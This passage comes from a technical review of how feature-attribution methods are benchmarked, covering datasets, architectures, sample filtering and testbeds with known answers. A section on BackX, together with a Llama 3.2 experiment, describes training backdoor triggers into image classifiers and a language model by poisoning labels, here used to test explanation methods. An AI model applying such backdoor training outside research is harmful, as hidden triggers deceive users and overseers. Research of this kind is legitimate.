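Jain and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, which made its predictions much less sensitive to the black squares. But the explanation then describes a different model, as with the rebuilt VGG-16. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes a correction to the outputs that requires only the probability of each class, so it also works without access to the network itself.

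## The models and datasets in common use

Methods that need only a model's outputs can in principle explain any classifier, but published comparisons mostly use photographs. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 comparisons of attribution methods in computer vision and found that all used only 2D images, not 3D scans or point clouds.

Recent benchmarks are broader, but in different ways. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) varies the data, from handwritten digits to full-size photographs. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) uses only ImageNet but varies the design of the network. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues) uses mostly medical image datasets. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and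 Gajjar, 2026) introduces FASS, a benchmark that measures only stability. *Benchmarking Explainable AI Methods for Vision Transformer-based Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis* (Cascone, Campiglia and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on a single network trained on photographs of the retina.

| Study | Year | Architectures | Datasets | Methods | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gevaert and colleagues | 2022 | Small convolutional network, ResNet-20, ResNet-18 | MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 14 | 2 (13 measures) |
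| Hesse and colleagues | 2024 | ResNets of several depths and designs, VGG-16, ViT-B/16, two networks with built-in explanations | ImageNet | 23 | 1 (1 measure) |
| Klein and colleagues (LATEC) | 2024 | Images: ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0, DeiT. Scans: 3D ResNet-18, 3D EfficientNet-b0, Simple3DFormer. Point clouds: PointNet, DGCNN, PC Transformer | Three of each kind, including ImageNet, OrganMNIST3D and ModelNet40 | 17 | 3 (20 measures) |
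| Jia and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-18 with added attention, DenseNet121, ViT-Tiny, Swin-Tiny | WM-811K wafer maps, MVTec AD | 3 | 3 (4 measures) |
| Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (FASS) | 2026 | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, COCO, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1 (3 measures) |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 2026 | ResNet-50, ViT-Base, CLIP | ImageNet, ten MedMNIST collections | 11 | 3 (6 measures) |
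| Cascone and colleagues | 2026 | One vision transformer, Dino2-DR | Annotated retinal photographs | 6 | 5 |

The method counts are not directly comparable. The 23 methods of Hesse and colleagues include five that appear twice, once with signed and once with absolute scores, and two networks that produce their own explanations. Not every method in LATEC runs on every network, so there are 378 combinations of method, network and dataset, or 7,560 when each is scored with all 20 measures.

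To achieve this breadth, LATEC scores only 50 inputs per combination, so the standard error of an average is about 14 per cent of the standard deviation. Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, use all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. LATEC also computes LIME and KernelSHAP from only 10 altered copies of each input, while LIME typically uses 1,000. Ten outputs cannot determine the coefficients of a linear model with ten or more features, so LATEC's low rankings for these two methods on images are weak evidence about how they perform at their usual settings.

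### Why ImageNet and ResNet-50 became the default

Anyone can download a VGG-16 or a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so a test on these networks requires no training. ImageNet's photographs show familiar things, which makes the heatmaps easy to discuss but also encourages people to judge them by how plausible they look.

VGG has a plain stack of convolutions and, in its standard version, no skip connections or batch normalisation, which suits methods that work backwards through the layers. The papers that introduced Grad-CAM and RISE both used VGG-16, which gave later researchers a reason to use it too. ResNet-50 is more accurate. In the versions that Hesse and colleagues started from, it classifies 76 per cent of validation images correctly, compared with 72 per cent for VGG-16.

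They chose ResNet-50 as their reference partly because many earlier papers had used it, and partly because its many variants let them change one design feature at a time. Klein and colleagues chose their architectures mainly for popularity. These choices are sensible, since few people would be interested in a result on an obscure network, but together they keep the default in place for reasons unrelated to how well it represents other networks.

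Even "ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet" can refer to different models. The PyTorch library torchvision distributes two sets of weights for it, an older one with about 76 per cent accuracy and a newer one with about 81 per cent. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* specifies the older set. If a paper names only the architecture, a reader repeating its test may use a different model.

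### What ViT, DeiT, Swin and CLIP added

ViT let researchers check whether findings from convolutional networks hold for a network that predicts from a CLS token. The original ViT needed much more training data than ImageNet provides to compete with convolutional networks. DeiT has the same architecture but uses a training recipe that works with ImageNet alone, which made it a convenient choice for benchmarks such as LATEC.

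Training data matters because a comparison with a poorly trained transformer is unfair. When Jia and colleagues trained a ViT from scratch on MVTec AD, it reached a balanced accuracy of 55 per cent on a two-class task, where guessing gives 50, so they used DeiT weights instead. They trained ViT-Tiny from scratch on their wafer maps, where it reached 80 per cent, compared with 90 for both convolutional networks. Differences between explanations on these networks may therefore reflect both each network's architecture and how well it learned the task.

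Jia and colleagues included Swin, which combines attention like ViT's with a grid like ResNet's, to find out which of the two properties matters for Grad-CAM.

CLIP learns to match images with captions instead of predicting one of a fixed set of labels. Its image encoder can be an ordinary ViT, so comparing it with a ViT trained on labels could isolate the effect of the training objective. Kowsar and colleagues describe both of their transformers as ViT-B/32, but the supplement lists the ImageNet ViT with 16-pixel patches. That gives it four times as many patches as CLIP, so the two models differ in patch size as well as training. CLIP also has no fixed classifier layer. It normally scores a class by comparing the image with a caption such as "a photo of a dog", so the result depends on the caption's wording.

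Most of these image networks are small by current standards. Jia and colleagues' networks have 5 to 28 million parameters, ViT-B/16 has about 86 million and VGG-16 about 138 million. Achtibat and colleagues tested their propagation rules on larger language models, LLaMa 2 with 7 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7b with about 47 billion. The largest language models in use are bigger still, and many are available only through an interface that returns text. Gradient, attention and propagation methods need access to the weights, so only the developers can test them on those models.

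### What small images cannot show

MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Both take little compute to use. Gevaert and colleagues needed only two convolutional layers and a small classifier for MNIST, and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10.

In both datasets the object usually fills most of the frame, so there is little background for a map to highlight by mistake. Removing pixels is also less disruptive on MNIST. If a test blacks out part of an 8, the rest may look like a 3, which is an ordinary MNIST image. A method can therefore pass a removal test on digits without the out-of-distribution problem arising.

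Some measures do not work on both small and large images. One test by Gevaert and colleagues adds an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the prediction, and checks whether the explanation map highlights it. They could create such patches only for their three datasets of 224 × 224 pixel images. Klein and colleagues suspect that common complexity measures, first demonstrated on small images, work poorly on large ones because they treat every pixel separately. Gevaert and colleagues tested eight datasets and found that results on one did not necessarily hold on another.

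Enlarging small images does not solve this. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stretched CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels and gave them to networks that predicted the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for deer, a CIFAR-10 class, so the map for a blurred deer explains a prediction of some other class. They argue that the mismatch does not affect stability, because the same network processes both versions of each image. That is true, but the stability of these maps is limited evidence about maps for predictions that a user would rely on.

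Their COCO experiment raises a more serious doubt. They replaced each network's classifier layer with a new one for COCO's 80 object types but do not report any training on COCO. If the new layer kept its random starting weights, its outputs do not correspond to any objects, and the maps explain a random combination of features.

### Marked regions and medical collections

Localisation tests need images in which someone has marked the relevant region. Nishankar and colleagues used ImageNet-S, which works with the standard ImageNet networks. For industrial inspection, MVTec AD has 5,354 images in 15 categories, from carpets to transistors, with a mask for each defect. Jia and colleagues pooled all the categories into a two-class task, good or defective, so the "defective" class includes torn leather and bent metal, which have little in common visually.

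More recent tests use larger images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) includes two further inspection datasets, VisA and Real-IAD, and CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes with outlined tumours. It also scores a map that favours the centre of the image without using the model. On one measure, where a random map gets 0.500, the centre map gets 0.688 on VisA and LIME gets 0.656. On crops from the slides, the centre map gets 0.681 and LIME gets 0.599. This is probably because people tend to put the important part in the middle when they photograph or crop images. A score well above chance therefore doesn't prove that a map depends on the model. On whole slides, where tumours can be anywhere, the centre map falls to 0.564 and LIME reaches 0.744.

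Medical benchmarks use expert-drawn outlines where these exist. Cascone and colleagues used retinal photographs with marked lesions and found that no method was best on every criterion. MedMNIST, the most convenient medical collection, provides labels but no outlines. It covers many kinds of imaging in a standard format, originally at 28 × 28 pixels. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged the smaller images to 224 × 224 and grouped their ten MedMNIST datasets into radiology, eye images, microscopy, skin images and ultrasound. The test sets range from 156 images for breast ultrasound to more than 47,000 for kidney tissue, of which they sampled 5,000.

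Kowsar and colleagues had no outlines of the diseased tissue, so they could not measure localisation in the usual sense. The two measures they list as localisation start with a blurred image, restore the highest-scored regions and record the model's output. These measures test faithfulness and do not show whether a map covers that tissue.

### What replaces the pixel in other data

**3D scans.** The unit is the voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume. The usual models are 3D versions of image networks, such as 3D ResNet-18. LATEC tests them on scans of organs, adrenal glands and blood vessels. Occlusion covers a cube of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels instead of a square.

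**Point clouds.** Each point has three coordinates, and the user has to combine their scores into one score for the point. PointNet is the standard model, and LATEC again provides a benchmark, using ModelNet40 with 1,024 points per object. A point has no colour to black out, so most of LATEC's removal tests move it to the centre. The network still receives the same number of points, but the moved ones may lie where the object has no surface.

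For tabular data, explanations score each column. Tests typically use small fully connected networks, often alongside logistic regression or tree-based models. OpenXAI is a well-known benchmark. Categorical columns need care because each one usually becomes several inputs. An occupation column with 14 possible values, for example, becomes 14 inputs of zero or one, and the user has to add up their scores to explain the original column. A gradient for one of these inputs also describes a change that cannot happen, such as a small increase in the input for "plumber", which can only be zero or one.

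For text, explanations score each token, which may be a word or part of one. Many tests use BERT or a related transformer to classify sentences, and the M4 benchmark covers text as well as images. The network represents each token as a vector of several hundred numbers, so a gradient method first has to reduce these to one score. If a word has three tokens with scores of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, summing them gives the word a score of 0.3, while taking the maximum gives it 0.5. Two studies with identical token scores can therefore rank words differently.

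**Time series.** The unit of explanation is the value of one variable at one moment. A ten-second heart recording with 12 channels and 500 readings per second has 60,000 such values. Removing a single reading has little effect because neighbouring readings carry much the same information, so tests often remove a whole interval. Common models are recurrent networks, which read the series step by step, and convolutional networks, which slide filters along it. The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues includes both, as well as transformers.

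**Graphs.** The unit of explanation may be a node, a link between nodes or a property of a node, such as an atom, a bond or an atom's charge in a molecule. Graph convolutional networks are the usual choice of model, and GraphXAI is a benchmark for explanations of them. Removing an atom also removes its bonds and may leave a molecule that could not exist, which makes the input out-of-distribution for the model.

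Scores for different kinds of data are hard to compare. Klein and colleagues left language out of LATEC because it has its own methods and measures, and they thought this made a large comparison with images infeasible.

### Quantus, OpenXAI and M4

Shared toolkits save researchers from reimplementing every measure. Quantus supplies the measures, and its users bring their own model, data and attribution maps. OpenXAI also provides tabular datasets and trained models, so different groups can test a new method under the same conditions. M4 compares the faithfulness of methods across several measures, models and types of data.

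Researchers also build on these toolkits. Klein and colleagues based LATEC's 3D versions on code from Quantus and from Captum, a library of attribution methods. They published their trained models along with 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores, so a researcher with a new measure can apply it to existing maps. They advise against storing the maps at lower precision to save space, because when they went from 64 to 32 bits, some maps were rounded to zero and some scores became invalid.

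In April 2026, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar described Quantus, OpenXAI, M4 and LATEC as mature infrastructure, but criticised how they measure stability. They mainly object that these tools do not check whether the prediction stayed the same when the input changed. Quantus assumes that it did. If a small rotation changes the prediction from "wolf" to "husky", the explanation should change too, but a stability score wrongly counts this against the explanation method. They also object that the tools reduce stability to a single number, though this is less convincing for LATEC, which reports six robustness measures separately.

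### Which images and models the filters remove

Many benchmarks discard part of their data before scoring maps. Gevaert and colleagues used 256 correctly classified images from each dataset, and Kowsar and colleagues also kept only correct predictions. This filtering avoids explaining near-random decisions. It also helps localisation tests, which compare a map with an outline of the true object, because a wrong prediction may depend on something else in the picture.

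The filter removes wrong predictions, which are often the ones people want explained. Based on the accuracies Hesse and colleagues list, it would discard 28 per cent of ImageNet validation images for VGG-16, 24 per cent for ResNet-50 and 19 per cent for ViT-B/16. Each network is then tested on its own set of images. A study can use only the images that every network classifies correctly, as Jia and colleagues did in one check, but these are the easiest images. Kowsar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of wrong predictions matter in clinics and need further study.

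Some tests keep only images that the network classifies with high confidence. This filter matters for tests that use grids of several photographs, like those of Rao and colleagues, because they assume that the evidence for each class lies in its own photograph. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the filter does not guarantee this. One grid contained two dogs of different breeds, and the second dog influenced the score for the first, even though the network had classified each correctly as a single image. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful, but the test penalises it.

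A confidence threshold of 0.99 is strict, requiring the winning logit in a two-class model to lead by at least ln 99, or about 4.6. An image with a lead of 3 has a confidence of 0.953 and fails. Doubling all the logits would raise its confidence to 0.998, enough to pass, without changing any predicted class. The filter therefore favours overconfident networks as well as easy images. It also removes photographs with several plausible labels, where evidence against a class is likely to matter most. Hesse and colleagues object similarly to an earlier study that kept only the 250 images classified correctly with the highest confidence, since these may not represent the rest.

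**Model quality.** Kowsar and colleagues kept only combinations of model and dataset with a test AUC of at least 0.80. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random image of a class a higher score for that class than a random image from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The threshold prevents an explanation method from scoring poorly because the model learned nothing. It also excludes weak models, although finding out why a model performs badly is a common reason to explain it.

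AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can pass a check based on AUC and still assign every image to the same class. The supplement reports that ResNet-50 does this on TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST. All eleven methods got exactly 0.500 on both measures that restore a blurred image, so these measures could not distinguish between them. Keeping only correct predictions makes the problem worse, because the remaining images all belong to the one class the model predicts. The supplement still gives average ranks for both datasets.

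**Unchanged predictions.** FASS compares two maps only if the network predicts the same class before and after the change to the image. This answers the wolf and husky objection, but excludes images near the boundary between classes, where explanations may be least stable. It is unclear how many images met this condition, because the paper's figures contradict each other. It reports an average of 63.3 per cent for ImageNet, but the highest rates it reports on any dataset for each of its five changes average only 41 per cent.

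**Class balance.** About 85 per cent of the labelled wafers in WM-811K have no defect. Jia and colleagues tested 22 wafers from each of the nine classes, so defect-free wafers don't dominate the average but make up only 11 per cent of the test. DenseNet121's blank Grad-CAM maps occurred mostly on defect-free wafers, so an engineer on a production line would see them far more often than the test suggests.

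## Testbeds in which the right answer is known

Ordinary datasets don't record what a network used to produce its output. Testbeds with known answers provide part of that record. Researchers build them by planting a feature in the training data, writing the network's weights by hand, or cutting the connections between part of an image and the output.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, introduced BAM, a dataset of 100,000 composite images. They cut out objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them onto scenes of ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each pair. Every image therefore has an object label and a scene label, and they trained a separate ResNet-50 to predict each.

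Yang and Kim checked that a pasted dog mattered more to the object network than to the scene network. The object network classified 91.1 per cent of test images correctly. Its accuracy was 93.1 per cent when a grey background replaced the scene, and 9.7 per cent, about chance, when the object was missing. The scene network's accuracy was 95.5 per cent when the objects were missing and 9.8 per cent when only the objects remained.

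Their main score is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus the same average in the scene network. A method that gives every pixel zero attribution therefore scores zero. Grad-CAM scored highest among the methods that score pixels. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that passes back only positive signals, produced similar maps for both networks. The ranking depends on the measure used. Plain gradients scored low on this measure, but they and Grad-CAM were the most likely to give a pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covered.

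Another of Yang and Kim's tests adds a dog-like patch to an image, adjusts the patch until the network's outputs barely change, and checks whether the attribution in that area changes by more than 10 per cent. For most methods other than plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the attribution changed by more than this in over 80 per cent of images. Yang and Kim count this as an error, but a patch can leave the output unchanged because its positive and negative effects cancel, and an attribution that reflects those effects may then be right.

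BAM also has a finer version, in which dogs appear in every image of one scene class, two classes, or any number up to all ten. The more classes have dogs, the less a dog helps identify the scene, so its attribution should fall. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing them reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. The loss shrinks mostly in one step, from between 14 and 21 points when one to six classes have dogs to at most 2 points when seven or more do. A method therefore probably needs only to distinguish these two groups of networks, not to rank the networks within them.

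### Whether the network learned the planted feature

A planted feature is the right answer only if the network has learned to use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, one per class, each with a shape in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when given only the edge shapes. Given only the central shapes, it was right half the time, which is chance. A test that required an attribution map to cover both shapes would have penalised a map that faithfully highlighted only the edge shape.

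The same problem arises in datasets with more than two training images. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) placed shapes on textured backgrounds and made every combination equally common, so that the background carried no information about the label. Three gradient-based methods put about 95 per cent of the attribution on the shape for a small convolutional network, but only about 70 per cent for a small vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the transformer lacks the convolutional network's built-in preference for local patterns. The dataset cannot show whether the other 30 per cent is an error in the maps or an accurate record of a network that responds to the background.

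Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar fault in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background also indicated the class. The dataset's creators expected a correct map to highlight only the background, but a model trained on the dataset was highly accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone.

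Their solution is to destroy the other evidence. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability $r$ and otherwise flipped it. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are coin tosses. They then altered every image that now had the positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r),$$

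which is 0.5 here. The chance that such a network gets at least 95 per cent of 200 test images right is below 1 in $10^{43}$, so high accuracy proves that a network uses the alteration.

Since nothing else predicts the label, Zhou and colleagues expected almost all the attribution to fall on the altered region. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 of which exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and tested gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, but it put only 69 per cent of its attribution on the altered regions, which covered 40 per cent of the image on average. Results also varied with the kind of alteration, and the attributions from many methods hardly changed as a network came to rely on the alteration during training.

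A network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class. In an image without a watermark, attribution should then fall where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution to any region that any of the alterations could have changed as correct. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can hide an existing watermark but cannot add a missing one.

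Expecting a faithful map to place nearly 100 per cent of its attribution on the watermark is somewhat too strict. High accuracy limits how often the rest of the photograph changes the decision, but not how far it moves the score. Suppose the watermark moves the score from −5 to 5 and the rest of the photograph adds or subtracts up to 4. Every prediction is then correct, yet a faithful map still gives the rest of the photograph a substantial share. Some of the 31 per cent that SHAP places outside the watermark may therefore be accurate.

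The same technique works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with an attention layer reached over 97 per cent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received an average of 10.3 per cent of the attention over eleven training runs, only slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words. One reason may be that the recurrent network below the attention layer had already combined information from neighbouring words, so attention to a nearby noun could still pick up the article. The result is good evidence against reading attention weights like these as scores of each word's importance, but it does not test attribution maps that trace the combined information back to the input words.

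### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network. The network behaves normally until the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and then predicts whatever class the attacker chose. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use this as a testbed called BackX:

1. They add a trigger to some training images, change the labels of those images to the target class, and retrain the network.
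2. They show the network a test image with the trigger, and it predicts the target class.
3. An attribution method explains that prediction.
4. They replace the top-scored pixels with the same pixels from the image without the trigger.
5. They measure how far the outputs return to their values for the clean image.

If $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the image with the trigger and $\hat x$ the partly restored one, the share of the trigger's effect on the target logit $f$ that remains is

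$$\Delta f = \frac{f(\hat x) - f(x)}{f(\tilde x) - f(x)}.$$

If the target class's logit is 2 for the clean image, 10 with the trigger and 4 after the repair, then $\Delta f = 2/8 = 0.25$. The original class's score should also recover. Yang and colleagues include this condition because a map that resembles an adversarial attack might lower the target class's score without restoring the original class's score.

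The replacement pixels come from the same photograph, so the repair leaves no grey patch. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the out-of-distribution problem, since a half-erased trigger is also unusual. They argue that the disturbance is small because the trigger changes the image only slightly.

BackX also measures recall, the share of the trigger's area that the map marks. Recall is a weaker test because a network may react to only part of the trigger. If one letter of a watermark activates the backdoor, a map that marks only that letter restores the prediction but has low recall.

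Yang and colleagues rate BackX at 3.5 out of 4 on a list of desirable properties, higher than any other group of benchmarks they consider, but they drew up the list themselves. They left out LIME, SHAP and occlusion because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding, and layer-wise relevance propagation because it violates some axioms. Testing these methods on a trigger with a known position would have been a good way to find out whether those objections matter in practice.

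Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to reply with a fixed token whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably. On that version, removing one token at a time put all the attribution on the trigger word (1.000), compared with 0.669 for a sampling estimate of Shapley values, 0.367 for LIME and 0.040 for Integrated Gradients. On the other version, no method exceeded 0.078. The methods and prompts were the same for both, so the gap probably reflects how firmly each model had learned the trigger.

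### Computer-generated scenes

CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. The software that draws each scene also provides the outline of every object, so researchers can compare an explanation map with the outlines of the objects that a question concerns. Yang and colleagues point out that the objects cast shadows, which can carry evidence outside the outlines. The network also learns from training how to answer, so it may not use the whole object.

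FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with removable parts, allows a more direct check because a researcher can draw the same bird without its beak and see how much the network's output changes. This measures what the trained network uses, even if its makers intended it to learn something else. The new picture also has no hole where the beak was, but a bird without a beak is still an unfamiliar input unless the training images included beakless birds. Duplicate evidence, such as a beak and a tail that each identify the species, causes the same problem as in the occlusion test.

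### Unit tests with hand-made networks

Nobody needs to ask what a network has learned if a person wrote its weights. XAI-Units borrows the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. For tables, it pairs seven kinds of synthetic data with small hand-made networks. In one of these tests, some inputs add the same amount to the logit of every class. A simple case with two classes is

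$$S_1 = 2x_1 + x_3, \qquad S_2 = x_2 + x_3 .$$

For the input (1, 1, 5), the logits are 7 and 6, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. With $x_3 = 0$, the logits are 2 and 1, and the probabilities do not change. The right score for $x_3$ is therefore 0 if the method explains the probability, but 5 if it explains the logit.

Most methods had an error of 0.000 on this test. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, which Lee and colleagues traced to the Captum library. DeepLIFT's designers recommend computing contributions to the logits and then subtracting each input's average contribution across the classes. In the example, $x_3$ contributes 5 to both logits, so subtracting the average leaves zero. The input $x_1$ contributes 2 and 0, which become 1 and −1. Captum applied this correction when explaining the probabilities but not when explaining the logits. When Lee and colleagues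 applied it to the logits, the error fell to 0.000. On a photograph, where the right answer is unknown, the mistake would have shown up only as a heatmap that disagreed with the others.

Other tests cover a plain weighted sum, inputs that cancel each other, inputs that change another input's weight, zeros that carry meaning, and logical formulas. The table gives the mean squared error on the hand-made networks.

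| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interaction | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |

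Some of these errors are clearly faults of the method. For example, input times gradient gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero, even a heart rate of zero, which means the patient's heart has stopped.

The interaction test is harder to interpret because, even with every weight known, the expected answer depends on a decision about how to divide a joint effect. Suppose an input of 2 has a weight of 1, or a weight of 3 when a switch is on. With the switch on, the output is 6. Input times gradient multiplies the input by its current weight, which gives 6. This method has no error on the test, so 6 must be the expected answer. The Shapley value, with zero as the baseline, averages the 2 that the input adds while the switch is off and the 6 it adds while the switch is on, so the input gets 4 and the switch gets 2. The test counts this as an error, although it is the correct Shapley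 value.

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, yet their errors on the logical AND are 0.355 and 0.010, respectively. Lee and colleagues attribute poor results like KernelSHAP's to its linear model, which they say fits non-linear networks poorly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any function if it queries all combinations of inputs, and ten inputs have only 1,024 combinations. The more likely cause is too few queries, in which case the 0.355 error reflects the number of queries chosen more than the method itself.

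### Tables with a known distribution

When columns of a table are correlated, even a fully known model may not be enough to determine the right attributions, because some definitions of a missing value also depend on how the columns vary together. XAI-Bench deals with this by sampling its tables from common statistical distributions. Lee and colleagues note that one can then derive the right attributions from the distribution.

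Take two normally distributed columns with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a model that outputs the first column unchanged. In a row with the values 2 and 1, knowing only the second value raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(2-0) + (2-0.8)\big] = 1.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8-0) + (2-2)\big] = 0.4 .$$

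The marginal version gives 2 and 0. In a real table, a tester would have to estimate the expected value of 0.8 from data, and could mistake an error in that estimate for an error in the explanation. A synthetic table removes this uncertainty, but the tester still has to choose between the conditional and marginal answers.

Knowing the data distribution does not help in testing explanations of a trained model if the reference answers assume an ideal one. OpenXAI includes a generator of synthetic tabular data with known attributions that hold for the most accurate possible model, but Lee and colleagues point out that they may not hold for a trained, imperfect model.

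### A network that counts colours

AttributionLab extends hand-set weights to images. Each image has four patches on a dark background, and about half the pixels in a patch have that patch's colour. The network's task is to identify the colour with the most pixels. Zhang and colleagues built the network from standard types of layers, and one version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights.

The first layers recognise colours with a small circuit that detects a whole number $N$:

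$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is larger than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To detect 5, the circuit subtracts "larger than 5" from "larger than 4". The result is 1 − 0 = 1 for an input of 5, 1 − 1 = 0 for 6, and 0 − 0 = 0 for 4. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour through $\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$, which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the matching pixels, so the logit of each colour is its pixel count.

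Pixels of the winning colour should therefore score 1 and background pixels 0. Pixels of the three other patch colours should score −1, because they lower the winning colour's probability. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation found most of the positive pixels but none of the negative ones, which is expected if they explain the logit, because the other colours don't contribute to it. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. LIME's results depended strongly on the segmentation algorithm and improved substantially with SAM, a neural network for segmenting images.

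Integrated Gradients became much more precise when Zhang and colleagues replaced its usual black baseline with the true background colour, which is almost black (20 in each channel). They conclude that finding an accurate baseline is a promising way to improve such methods. But part of the gain follows directly from the formula, which gives any pixel identical to the baseline a score of zero, so the testers' choice of baseline had already marked the background pixels as irrelevant.

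Training would also be unlikely to produce anything like the number detector. Between whole numbers, $I_N$ rises with slope 1 from $N-1$ to $N$ and falls with slope −1 from $N$ to $N+1$. A pixel of the right colour sits exactly at the peak, where the gradient depends on a software convention. A poor score for a gradient method on this network is therefore weak evidence against the method.

### Whether removal scores match the known answer

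AttributionLab can also check the metrics used to evaluate explanation methods, because its right answers are known. Deletion and insertion scores summarise the model's confidence as top-scored pixels are removed from an image or restored to it. They are popular because they need no right answer, and AttributionLab can show whether they rank methods correctly. Zhang and colleagues also included Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of those pixels' scores.

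To imitate a trained network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar inputs, they added channels that react to any unknown colour and feed into the counting layers at random. Black is an unknown colour to this network, and black is what the removal tests put in place of a pixel. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods by each test and by agreement with the known answer, and reported the rank correlations. Most of these correlations do not match the ranks printed beside them. For insertion on the first network, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 114, so the correlation is

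$$1 - \frac{6 \times 114}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} = -0.36,$$

while the paper gives 0.02.

| Network | Known answer | Correlations | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unknown colours | Positive pixels | As printed | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | | From the ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Labelled as not reacting | All relevant pixels | As printed | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
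| | | From the ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Either the ranks or the correlations are wrong. If the ranks are right, deletion and insertion scores had no useful relation to the known answer on the first network and a fairly good one on the second. That would seem to be stronger support than the printed figures for the paper's conclusion that unfamiliar inputs make removal tests unreliable.

However, the deletion test ranked the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so the rise from −0.19 to 0.67 comes entirely from the other ranking, which uses only positive pixels in one case and all relevant pixels in the other. Zhang and colleagues also describe the second network inconsistently. In one passage, its colour detector still reacts to unknown colours. With only eight methods, a correlation must be about 0.74 or higher to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and only the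 0.76 is. The experiment shows that removal scores can disagree badly with a known answer, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

In a simpler setting, the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. The correlations here do match the ranks and are nearly perfect, at 0.94 for insertion, 0.98 for deletion and 1.00 for Sensitivity-N. The usual tests don't work on such an output, so Zhang and colleagues removed one pixel at a time and counted a success whenever the output changed. The near-perfect agreement is largely a result of this test design, because the output changes exactly when the removed pixel is white, and the white pixels are also the known answer.

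### Cutting the connections

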